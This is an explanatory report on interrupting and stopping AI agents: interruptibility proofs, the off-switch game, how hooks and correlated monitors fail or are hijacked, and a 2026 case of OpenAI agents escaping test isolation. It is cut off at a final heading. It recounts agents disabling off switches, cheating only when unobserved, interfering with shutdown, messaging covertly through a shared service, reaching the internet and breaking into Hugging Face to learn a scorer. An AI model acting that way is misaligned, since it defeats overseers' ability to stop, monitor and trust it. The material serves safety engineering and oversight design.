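The agent is safely interruptible if, for any trigger and any interruption policy, θ can rise towards 1 while the agent's own policy becomes as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task.

θ has to start below 1 because an agent that is always pulled out of a situation never finds out where it leads. One schedule that satisfies the proofs is θ = 1 − *c*/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps so far and *c* is a constant of at most 1. With *c* = 1, the software would still ignore about 7% of stop commands after a million steps. A smaller constant reduces that share, but a designer who needs every stop to work cannot rely on this guarantee.

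Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Many methods keep a table of Q-values. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated total of future rewards if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the action earns a reward *r* and leads to situation *s*′. A method called Q-learning then moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) part of the way towards

*r* + γ max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

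where γ, a number below 1, is the discount on later rewards. The maximum means that the update assumes the best next action, even if an operator is about to force a different one. Another method, Sarsa, uses the next action the agent really takes:

*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

If an operator forces that action, its cost enters the estimate.

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa with a choice between two routes, using a discount factor γ of 0.5. The first route gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 2, but it passes through a place where an operator may force an action that earns no reward. The second avoids that place and gives 0.9 at every step, for a total of 1.8. If the operator steps in at least half the time, the first route's total falls below 1.75, so Sarsa learns to take the second route, while Q-learning still learns to take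 the first. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. It updates from an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

### Why safe learners can be unsafe together

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam sits in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Each car earns a reward for reaching its destination quickly and a penalty for getting too close to the vehicle ahead. Without interruptions, the cars learn to drive fast and far apart.

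Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars. But he doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close, because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car therefore gets more reward by following closely, despite the penalty, and learns to do so. When it snows and Adam needs to slow down, he is afraid to brake.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build stop mechanisms that operate outside an agent's reasoning, so that the agent cannot simply ignore a stop. This would not have helped Adam, whose brake still works, because the cars changed his willingness to use it.

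Giving each car a safely interruptible learning method would not solve the problem either. Such a method disregards forced changes to a car's own actions, but nobody ever forces Bob's car to do anything, so it learns from Adam's braking as it would from any other traffic. The single-agent proofs assume that what happens next depends only on the current situation and the agent's own action. That assumption fails when other agents are also learning and being interrupted.

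A purchasing team could develop a similar habit. Suppose the manager avoids pausing the team while a payment is in progress, because a halt could leave the payment half finished. If the company trains the planner on how much the team gets done, the planner might learn to schedule the work so that some payment is always in progress. The manager would then rarely feel able to press the pause button, even though no agent had tampered with it.

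The original definition is also hard to apply to a team. It compares an agent with the best possible policy, but in a team the best policy for each agent depends on what the others do, and many learning methods never settle on one. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility, which concerns each step of learning instead of the final result. It has two conditions:

1. **Continued exploration.** The agents keep trying every combination of actions in every situation, even as θ rises towards 1.
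2. **Independent updates.** Given the current situation, the action and all the agents' Q-values, the probability of each possible update to an agent's Q-values is the same whatever the value of θ.

In symbols, with **Q**<sub>*t*</sub> for the Q-values of all agents at step *t*, the second condition for agent *i* is

P(*Q*<sup>(*i*)</sup><sub>*t*+1</sub> | **Q**<sub>*t*</sub>, *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, θ) = P(*Q*<sup>(*i*)</sup><sub>*t*+1</sub> | **Q**<sub>*t*</sub>, *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>)

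Interruptions still have some influence under these conditions. If operators keep pushing the agents into certain situations, the agents will update their estimates for those situations more often. Where a team could settle into several stable patterns of behaviour, the extra updates may make one of them more likely.

### What each agent has to observe

A learning rule is neutral if its update formula does not use θ and the recorded experience does not depend on θ once the situation, the Q-values and every agent's actions are known. Q-learning is neutral because it records only the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. Ordinary Sarsa also records the next action, which an operator may have forced, so it is not neutral, but the modified version of Sarsa is.

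For a single agent, a neutral rule and enough exploration satisfy both conditions. They also do so in a team if every agent observes the joint action (the actions of all the agents) and keeps a separate Q-value for each combination. An interruption can change which combination occurs, but not what follows from it. If Bob's car recorded "I follow closely and Adam brakes" separately from "I follow closely and Adam drives on", Adam's interruptions would not distort either value. They could still influence how the car uses those values to choose an action, particularly if it tries to predict what Adam will do. El Mhamdi and colleagues say the second condition would then have to cover those predictions too.

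Observing joint actions takes more resources as a team grows. If each agent has five possible actions, four agents have 625 combinations and ten have nearly ten million. Many systems therefore use independent learners, each of which keeps Q-values only for its own actions.

Independent learners can fail even in a very simple game. Two agents, A and B, each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. An interruption forces A to choose 0 and B to choose 1. Both use Q-learning and pick an action at random with probability ε. If B currently favours 1, then A's chance of a reward when it plays 0 is

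(ε/2)(1 − θ)

because B has to escape interruption, explore, and happen to pick 0. This depends on θ, so the second condition fails. With ε = 0.2, raising θ from 0 to 0.9 lowers A's chance from 10% to 1%. If B favours 0, the drop is from 90% to 9%, so A comes to treat 0 as a bad choice although B would nearly always match it if left alone.

The remedy is to tell every agent, after each step, whether any agent was interrupted. The agents then discard every step with an interruption and learn from the rest. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, with a neutral rule and enough exploration, this restores both conditions. But discarding steps wastes experience. If operators independently interrupt each of ten agents on 10% of steps, the team can learn from only about 35% of them.

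Discarding interrupted steps can also mislead the agents. Orseau and Armstrong warn that it may introduce its own bias. The proof by El Mhamdi and colleagues avoids this because, in their model, an interruption may depend on the situation but not on the action's outcome. But if the manager pauses the buyer only after a supplier delivers damaged goods, and the company deletes those cases, the remaining records will show no damaged deliveries. Discarding interrupted steps is therefore safer when the hook fires before a tool call than when the call's result triggers it.

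### How far the results apply to language models

Most of the assumptions behind these proofs do not hold for a team of language models.

| Assumption | Language-model agents |
|---|---|
| Each situation and action has its own entry in a table | A neural network stores everything together, so training on one case changes others |
| Agents try every action in every situation repeatedly | Long conversations rarely repeat exactly |
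| Every agent observes the whole situation | Each agent reads only its own messages and files |
| Agents do not communicate | Agents exchange messages and may discuss a pause |
| An interruption changes the action, not what the agent observes | A refusal usually reaches the agent as text |
| Agents can learn that an interruption took place | The runtime can record every use of a hook |

Only the last assumption is easy to satisfy. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks for later work and warn that a network may adapt too closely to the situations that interruptions push it into.

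The training methods also differ. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which make an output more likely if it led to a high reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists these among the methods that are not safely interruptible without changes. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all methods of this general kind can easily be made safely interruptible.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tested which training methods lead agents to avoid intervention. In a small simulated world, a supervisor could stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning, or with a version of Sarsa that updates from the agent's own choices, usually left the switch alone. Agents trained with ordinary Sarsa usually disabled it, as did those trained with an evolution strategy, which searches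 directly for the policy that earns the most reward.

In another test, the agent could do a task honestly or cheat for extra reward. A supervisor first simulated the agent and cancelled the real task if the simulated agent cheated. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy produced agents that behaved honestly in the simulation and cheated in the real task. Q-learning produced agents that cheated in both, so the supervisor kept catching them. Langlois and Everitt call this arguably the better outcome, because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

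The methods whose agents left the off switch alone did poorly in a third test. An agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Agents trained with these methods drank the whisky, because the methods ignored every change to an agent's actions, including damage the agent had caused itself.

The finding that may matter most for language models is that Q-learning is unaffected by an intervention only if the record shows the action that was carried out. If the record instead shows the action the agent proposed, followed by the consequences of the intervention, the agent learns from those consequences as it would from any others. Agent software typically keeps this second kind of record. When a hook refuses the buyer's €400 order, the proposed order stays in the conversation, followed by an error message. A buyer trained on such records will learn from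 the refusal whichever training method the company uses.

Some of that learning is useful, since the buyer should stop proposing orders that break the rules. But two orders of €200 may earn the same reward as an order the manager would have approved. Training on rewards alone doesn't distinguish between these behaviours, so somebody has to check whether refusals fell because the buyer's orders improved or because it got better at disguising bad ones.

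The model usually stays fixed during a run, so a pause affects its training only if the developer later trains it on a record of that run. An agent with a lasting memory can adapt sooner. For example, a purchasing agent could write in its notes that the manager holds orders above €300, and read this the next morning.

Leaving interrupted runs out of the training data works only for some of them. If the team paused for scheduled maintenance, the pause has nothing to do with the quality of its work. If the manager paused it because of wrong orders, discarding the run also removes the evidence that the orders were wrong. The only bad orders left in the data would then be those that nobody noticed, some of which may have earned full rewards. It would be better to record why each hook fired, discard the runs paused for maintenance, and keep the corrections, penalizing the bad orders but not the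 pause.

Training can also teach agents to respond well to interventions. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) trains text-based agents to change their beliefs when an intervention is helpful and to resist it when it is misleading. This is sensible for suggestions from other agents, but a stop command should work even when the agent considers it a mistake.

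*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) reports that some leading language models have occasionally interfered with shutdown mechanisms when their tasks were incomplete.

### The off-switch game

Even an agent that has never been interrupted can have a reason to avoid interruption, if it can predict that being stopped would prevent it from reaching its goal. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would still choose to leave its off switch working.

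In their model, the agent aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the agent off. The action is worth *U* to the person, and switching off is worth 0.

Suppose *U* is equally likely to be +10 or −6, and the person knows which.

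- Acting at once is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The agent therefore gains 3 by leaving the switch alone. In general, if the person allows an action of value *U* with probability π(*U*), the gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}

where E is the average over what the agent believes about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative when the person always chooses correctly, and that it is positive if the agent thinks *U* could be either good or bad.

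The gain shrinks when the person makes mistakes. If the person decides correctly with probability *p*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

½ × 10*p* + ½ × (−6)(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 3

This exceeds 2 only if *p* is above 62.5%. With a less reliable person, the agent does better by acting at once.

Approval fatigue similarly weakens an agent's reason to ask for approval. Suppose a reviewer allows every good action but stops only 13.6% of the bad ones, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. Waiting is then worth about 2.4, so even a small loss from delay would make it better for the agent to bypass the reviewer.

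An agent that is certain of *U* gains nothing by waiting. If it is sure *U* is +10, it expects 10 from acting and at most 10 from waiting. If the person would wrongly switch it off even one time in ten, waiting is worth 9, so the agent bypasses the switch. Sometimes that is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But an agent that is certain and wrong would also bypass the switch.

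A very uncertain agent defers readily but is of little use, so designers can't solve this by making agents as uncertain as possible. The model also assumes that the agent can learn about *U* only from the person's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

The person may also know less than the agent. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even an agent that wants what the person wants can have new reasons to disable its off switch when each of them observes only part of the situation. For example, a buyer that has read a supplier's stock warning might expect the manager, who hasn't, to refuse an urgent order. If the agent can pass on everything it has observed, the person can safely have the final decision. This is another reason to include the evidence behind an order in the approval request.

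### Several agents with a switch

In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) extend the game to two agents and a person. Each agent can take one of two actions or ask the person to choose for it. They call the team corrigible, meaning open to correction, if the only stable outcome is for both agents to ask. An outcome is stable when neither agent could do better by changing only its own choice.

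When each agent's best action doesn't depend on what the other does, the result resembles the original game, and agents become more willing to ask as the person becomes more reliable. But if the agents think their interests might conflict, one agent's best action may depend on the other's. In part of the range the researchers calculated, these agents became less willing to ask as the person became more reliable, which the researchers describe as hard to predict by intuition. Both agents still asked under some combinations of beliefs, so a designer could aim for those.

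In another version, only one agent can ask a person for help, and it faces an opponent, as when a security agent defends a network. If the person is fully reliable and shares the defender's aims, a little uncertainty about the relevant outcomes is enough to make asking worthwhile. If the person chooses at random, asking is never better than acting alone. The researchers expect the defender to ask less often as the number of opponents and possible actions grows, because each answer then helps it less.

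A team can also avoid a stop by creating new agents, for example when the planner starts a second buyer while the first is paused. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many rounds and includes limits on how an agent may create others.

The two-agent calculations assume that the designer can set what the agents believe about their task and the person. Dable-Heath and colleagues leave open whether agents that continue to learn would keep those beliefs, or whether a team that starts out willing to ask could learn to stop asking.

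## How can a hook fail or become a target?

Even when no agent tries to avoid a hook, the hook can fail on its own or an outsider can misuse it. Hooks fail in five main ways.

| Failure | Example in the purchasing team |
|---|---|
| The hook does not fire | A price check takes the expected price from the researcher's quote, so an order based on a wrong quote passes |
| It fires wrongly | Prices rise in January, and a rule against large increases blocks every correct order |
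| It acts too late | The manager's stop command reaches the buyer at 10:15 instead of 10:07 |
| It stops the wrong part | A detector halts the buyer, and the researcher sends its wrong quotes to a second buyer |
| It breaks and takes the system with it | The server that runs the approval gate crashes, and every order waits |

A hook that does well in one respect may still fail in another. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, treats reliability, independence, response time and robustness as distinct properties of a protective barrier. For example, a stop switch that works every time may still be too slow for the buyer.

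A broken hook is also easy to overlook, because a team of agents whose hook never fires looks the same as a team without faults. Practice drills can expose the problem, but many companies have not held any. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, 79% had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time.

### Fail-open and fail-closed

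A fail-open hook lets the agents continue when the hook itself breaks. A fail-closed hook stops them.

Suppose the buyer's approval gate is down for an hour. If it fails closed, the company loses about €500 in late orders, the figure given earlier for halting a healthy team that long. If it fails open and the researcher starts sending wrong quotes as the hour begins, the company loses about €200 × (60 − 10) = €10,000. By the earlier rule for safety stops, failing closed is cheaper when the chance of a fault during the outage exceeds 500/10,500, or about 5%. The team in the earlier example had a fault on only 1% of mornings, so failing open would cost less on average, at €100 instead of about €500.

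But this calculation holds only if the outage and the fault are unrelated. If misbehaving agents overloaded the gate, or an attacker disabled it, the chance of a fault is far above 5%. A gate on costly or irreversible actions should therefore fail closed unless the operators know why it is down. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend that agents stop and refer the matter to a person when a situation is uncertain.

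Stopping a system is sometimes dangerous. Prevelakis and Spinellis (2007) explain in *The Athens Affair* that interrupting a telephone exchange disconnects calls, loses text messages and prevents people from reaching emergency services. If agents managed such an exchange, a hook that shut it down after every software error could lead to deaths. Keeping the exchange running on its last approved settings and blocking further changes would be safer.

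A hook can also fail differently for different actions. The purchasing team's gate could fail closed for orders and open for price searches, which do little harm. This is a form of what the agencies call graceful degradation, in which agents keep some functions when others fail.

### Combining several monitors

Adding monitors can reduce missed faults or false alarms, depending on how many must agree before the team stops. Suppose each monitor misses *m* = 5% of faults and raises a false alarm on *a* = 2% of healthy mornings, and the monitors err independently.

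If either of two monitors can stop the team, they miss a fault only when both miss it, which has probability *m*² = 0.25%. But the chance of a false stop rises to 1 − (1 − *a*)² = 3.96%. If both have to agree, the chance of a false stop falls to *a*² = 0.04%, but they miss 1 − (1 − *m*)² = 9.75% of faults. With three monitors and a majority vote, the team misses a fault when at least two monitors miss it:

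3*m*²(1 − *m*) + *m*³ ≈ 0.73%

The same formula with *a* in place of *m* gives the chance of a false stop, about 0.12%.

The last column of the table applies these rates to 10,000 mornings, 100 of which have a fault. As before, a missed fault costs €4,000 and a false stop €500.

| Who can stop the team | Faults missed | False stops | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 5% | 2% | €119,000 |
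| Either of two | 0.25% | 3.96% | €197,000 |
| Both of two together | 9.75% | 0.04% | €41,000 |
| Any two of three | 0.73% | 0.12% | €8,800 |

Letting either of two monitors stop the team misses the fewest faults, but it is the most expensive option here because healthy mornings are so common and each one is a chance for a false stop. It is cheaper than requiring two of three monitors to agree only if a missed fault costs more than about €400,000.

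### Errors that monitors share

These gains shrink if the same cause can defeat several monitors at once. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* adds a separate term for such causes. For two barriers, the chance that both fail is

*q* = *q*<sub>cc</sub> + (1 − *q*<sub>cc</sub>)*q*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>2</sub>

Here *q*<sub>cc</sub> is the chance that a common cause defeats both, and *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub> are their chances of failing separately when it doesn't.

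Suppose two monitors both take the product's name from the researcher's quote. Neither can detect when the quote names the wrong product, and such faults make up 1% of the total. Each monitor still misses 5% of faults overall, so *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub> are about 4%. Together the monitors miss 1.16% of faults instead of 0.25%, mostly because of the faults that neither can detect. Adding ten more monitors that read the same quote could not bring the figure below 1%.

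Engineers describe this problem with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with other components. In the example, it is 20%. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the beta factor to AI systems that audit one another, and argues that they are especially exposed to shared failures because they often have the same underlying model. In the extreme case, described in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), safeguards only ever fail together, so any number of monitors would miss the same 5%.

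Language models do share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models as judges that choose the better of two answers. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

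*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The three leading models, with a correlation of 0.56, are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Ten judges built on smaller open-weight models, with a correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to about 3.5. These figures measure lost statistical information and do not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

In general, the more errors two monitors share, the more the pair performs like one monitor. If each misses a fault with probability *m* and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss it is *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*). With *m* = 5% and a correlation of 0.56, that chance is 2.9%, almost twelve times the 0.25% expected if the misses were independent. Spotting faults in a running team is a different task from judging answers, so the real correlation could be higher or lower. Shared errors also make false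 alarms coincide, which slightly reduces false stops when either monitor can act alone.

Monitors bought from different companies may still make the same errors. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, errors correlated about as strongly between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). An earlier paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), did find more shared errors among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models. Leading models shared few errors with small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the best three.

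A majority vote can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best model alone reached 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. A hook that fired whenever any monitor objected would act even when only one monitor was right, but it would also act on every monitor's false alarms.

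Monitors are less likely to fail together if they rely on different information and equipment. The purchasing team could have a price rule on the ordering tool, a language model that compares each order with the original shopping list, and a daily limit enforced by the bank. None of these depends on the researcher for the product's name, and the bank's limit would still work if the company's server failed.

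### When the protection breaks the system

In July 2024, a shared error contributed to a worldwide failure of protective software. CrowdStrike, whose later AI kill switch is described above, makes security software that runs in the core of Windows, where it can observe and block other programs. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops.

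CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a type of detection rule that had 21 input fields, while the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Earlier tests and releases accepted anything in the last field, so the software never had to read it. The July update was the first to require a particular value in that field. The program that checked updates before release was written as if all 21 values would be supplied, so it approved the update. When the software on each machine tried to read the missing value, it crashed Windows.

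CrowdStrike's checking program could not catch the error because the program contained the same wrong assumption. The company trusted the program partly because earlier releases had passed its checks and then worked. CrowdStrike later made the software itself verify the number of values, and began releasing such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines.

CrowdStrike's faulty update was available for only 78 minutes, but recovery took much longer, with about 99% of the affected type of sensor back online by 29 July, ten days later. CrowdStrike's software did not control AI agents, but a hook in the same position on a machine could do the same damage.

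A company with ten purchasing teams could update the hooks on one team first and wait a day before updating the rest. A bad update would then halt one team instead of ten, but the other nine would wait a day longer for an urgent repair.

### Why a hook attracts attackers

An attacker who controls a hook can interfere with a whole team of agents without tricking each one separately. The hook may give the attacker access to every message and tool call. It can also halt the team, so the attacker could threaten to stop the agents' work unless the operator pays. If the hook can redirect agents too, the attacker could forge an instruction to use a certain supplier, and the agents, which are built to follow the hook, would send every order to a company the attacker owns.

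Telephone networks have faced a similar problem for decades. Many have interception functions that let the police, with a court's permission, listen to a suspect's calls.

In Greece, intruders used these functions to spy on the government. Prevelakis and Spinellis report that about 100 phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's, were illegally tapped from August 2004 until March 2005. Vodafone's exchanges could carry out interceptions, but the company had not bought the optional system for managing them. It therefore had no list of authorised interceptions to compare with the active ones. Technicians found the intrusion only after some text messages failed to arrive.

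Vodafone's response made the intruders harder to identify. The company removed their software at once, which almost certainly alerted them before investigators could trace the phones they were using. A later upgrade wiped access records, and the company destroyed visitor logs on its usual schedule. When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote their account in 2007, nobody had established who was responsible.

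On his blog, Spinellis notes that the security researcher Matt Blaze took the case as evidence that built-in interception functions become inviting targets. Another researcher, Steven Bellovin, made the same point and stressed that logs and procedures are important.

The United States has required telephone companies to build in such access since 1994. In 2024, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that attackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied data, including some information covered by court-ordered requests from law enforcement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025), public reports suggested that the attackers may have targeted the systems that provide court-approved access, but officials had not disclosed which systems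 or methods were involved. So there is less evidence than in the Greek case that the attackers controlled the interception functions themselves.

The attack led some experts to call for a rethink of the 1994 law, as Nextgov's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024) reports. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) describes a later intrusion into networks that the FBI itself uses to manage wiretaps.

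An attacker who seizes an agent hook can do more harm than one with a wiretap, because a hook can change what happens as well as observe it. The company still needs hooks to stop its own agents, so limiting each hook to the powers it needs is better than removing it. An attacker who seizes a hook that can only block orders can disrupt the purchasing team, but can't use that hook to choose its suppliers.

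### Protecting the stop channel

Stop commands should travel by a separate route from the agents' own messages. If both use the same queue, a flood of messages from faulty agents can delay a stop command, and an agent that can write to the queue might forge one. The separate route costs money to maintain and can fail unnoticed because people seldom use it.

A company needs another way to stop its agents if that route fails. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that in August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations not to rely only on safeguards built into a model or an agent framework. The centre said organisations should be able to halt agents at once, if necessary by restricting their network access and their communication with the model. An agent that can't reach its model can't make further decisions, but cutting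 the connection may also stop healthy agents that share it.

The hook has to verify who sent each command. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend cryptographic signatures, which let the hook check that a command came from someone with the right secret key and that nobody altered it on the way. The hook should also reject old commands, or an attacker could copy yesterday's genuine "resume" and send it again today. A serial number or expiry time on each command prevents this.

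If commands must be signed, a manager who has lost the key can't stop the team in an emergency, and a thief who has the key can send commands that look genuine. The hook could therefore require less proof for a stop than for a restart or redirection. For example, the manager might be able to stop the team by phoning an operator but need the key to change the team's supplier.

Agents should be easy to stop and hard to restart. Any employee who notices a wrong order could press a stop button, while a restart would need approval from two managers. Someone who steals one manager's key could then halt the work but not resume or redirect it. The drawback is more needless stops and slower restarts.

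Suppose three managers can approve a restart, and each independently has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes. At least one will answer in time in 99% of cases, at least two in 90%, and all three in 51%. Requiring two approvals is therefore practical on a normal working day, but all three managers may be away at the weekend.

The agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Approval by several agents adds less protection if they run on similar models. IT Brew also raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer has the authority to stop AI built into business software. The two should settle this before an emergency.

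Even if a button can only stop a team, an attacker can keep the team idle by pressing it after every restart. A limit on repeated stops reduces this risk. For example, after three automatic stops in an hour, further alarms could switch the buyer to manual approval instead of halting the whole team. The hook should not ignore further alarms once it reaches the limit, because an attacker could use up the three stops and then begin the real fraud. Manual approval protects the money, but it takes a person's time and can cause approval fatigue.

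Independent logs help to reveal when somebody has misused a hook. The agencies advise running agents where they can't write to the logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest a separate monitoring computer with its own software, so that intruders in the main system can't alter the records. The company could then compare the commands its managers issued each day with those its hooks carried out, which Vodafone could not do. If a hook carried out a redirection that no manager issued, either somebody forged the command or the system has a fault.

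Detailed logs take up storage space. Vodafone kept some of its logs for only five days because they shared limited space with billing data. Detailed logs also contain sensitive information, which makes them another target.

### When the controller is cut off

A stop command is useless if it can't reach the agents. Permissions that expire unless the controller renews them solve this problem, because the agents stop when they no longer receive renewals.

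Suppose the controller sends the ordering tool a renewal every minute, and each renewal permits orders for three and a half minutes. The researcher's quotes are wrong, as before, and the connection to the controller fails.

1. At 10:07:00, a renewal arrives and permits orders until 10:10:30.
2. At 10:07:10, the connection fails. The buyer still places orders at 10:08 and 10:10, while the next three renewals fail to arrive.
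3. At 10:10:30, the permission ends.
4. At 10:12, the ordering tool refuses the buyer's next order.

The buyer has spent €800 since the connection failed. Without an expiry time, an hour's outage would have let through 30 orders worth €12,000 in total. If renewals go out every *r* minutes and each lasts *l* minutes, the permission ends between *l* − *r* and *l* minutes after the connection fails. In this example, that is between two and a half and three and a half minutes.

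The ordering tool has to check the permission, since a buyer that checked its own permission could ignore the result. The tool also has to reject old copies of a renewal, or an attacker could reuse them to keep the permission from expiring.

A shorter permission stops the agents sooner but causes more needless halts. Suppose renewals go out every minute and each has a 1% chance of getting lost. If a permission lasted just over one minute, a single lost renewal would end it, and this would happen about five times in an eight-hour day. A permission of three and a half minutes would end only after three lost renewals in a row, which would happen about once in 2,000 days if the losses were independent. Real network failures often last several minutes, so needless halts would be more frequent than this.

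Expiry gives an attacker another way to halt the team, by cutting the controller's connection. If the buyer can see how much time remains, it might rush to place orders before the permission ends, much as traders may rush to sell before a trading halt.

If a complete stop would be dangerous, an agent can switch to a reduced mode when its permission expires. For example, the restocker could keep buying from its fixed price list, up to a total of €100, until the controller returned. This limits the loss from a longer outage without leaving the company short of basic supplies.

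The planner can defeat the arrangement if it can give a new buyer a permission that lasts all day. The agencies therefore want to prohibit agents from extending their own privileges. They would let agents delegate work without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted it. If every delegated permission ends no later than the one it came from, losing the controller eventually stops the new buyer too.

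## How quickly have real agents been stopped, and what must operators now be able to show?

Expiring permissions help when a controller loses contact with its agents, but in the most fully documented case of agents running out of control, the controllers never lost contact. Agents at OpenAI exchanged their first unauthorised message on 12 May 2026. Staff did not begin shutting them down for good until 19 July, 68 days later.

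### OpenAI's chances to intervene

The agents ran on OpenAI's research computers. Some were in training, and others were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can break into software. Most were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but many could install software from a shared service called Artifactory. Agents discovered they could leave notes for one another there, and later found they could reach the internet through it. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

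Nobody had designed these agents to work as a team. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. The three researchers, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, so they may have missed errors.

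The table follows the dates in a technical report by OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | None |
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent using the notes, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the July outage don't learn how serious this is |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the notes and to ExploitGym | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
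| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents makes Artifactory crash | OpenAI takes it offline, revokes the agents' credentials and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | None that OpenAI recognises | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | None |
| 19 July | A security alert arrives at 12:03 UTC | Staff begin stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |

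On 12 May, the agent's task depended on a file it couldn't reach, and it had no good way to give up, so it looked for help. The same problem returned in July. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

In late May, the people who noticed the problem had no way to escalate it to the people who could stop it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

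The responders of 27 June knew more. They had worked out that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the network, but they had no rule that made such behaviour a reason to stop. The technical report does not explain why on-call staff thought the test could continue.

The repair of 5 and 6 July fixed the service but not the agents' behaviour. OpenAI removed a shared credential and blocked the route by which agents had gained administrator access. Rebuilding Artifactory also erased the message board, but only by accident, because the leaders in charge hadn't understood its purpose. OpenAI then restarted the tests without confirming that the agents could no longer communicate or reach the internet. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it less than 47 hours later. The purchasing manager would make the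 same mistake by repairing a crashed ordering tool and restarting the team without checking the researcher's quotes.

After the restart, nobody was watching the agents closely enough. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not used it on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from this incident. An earlier alert might also have ended like the one on 27 June.

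### How the attack ended

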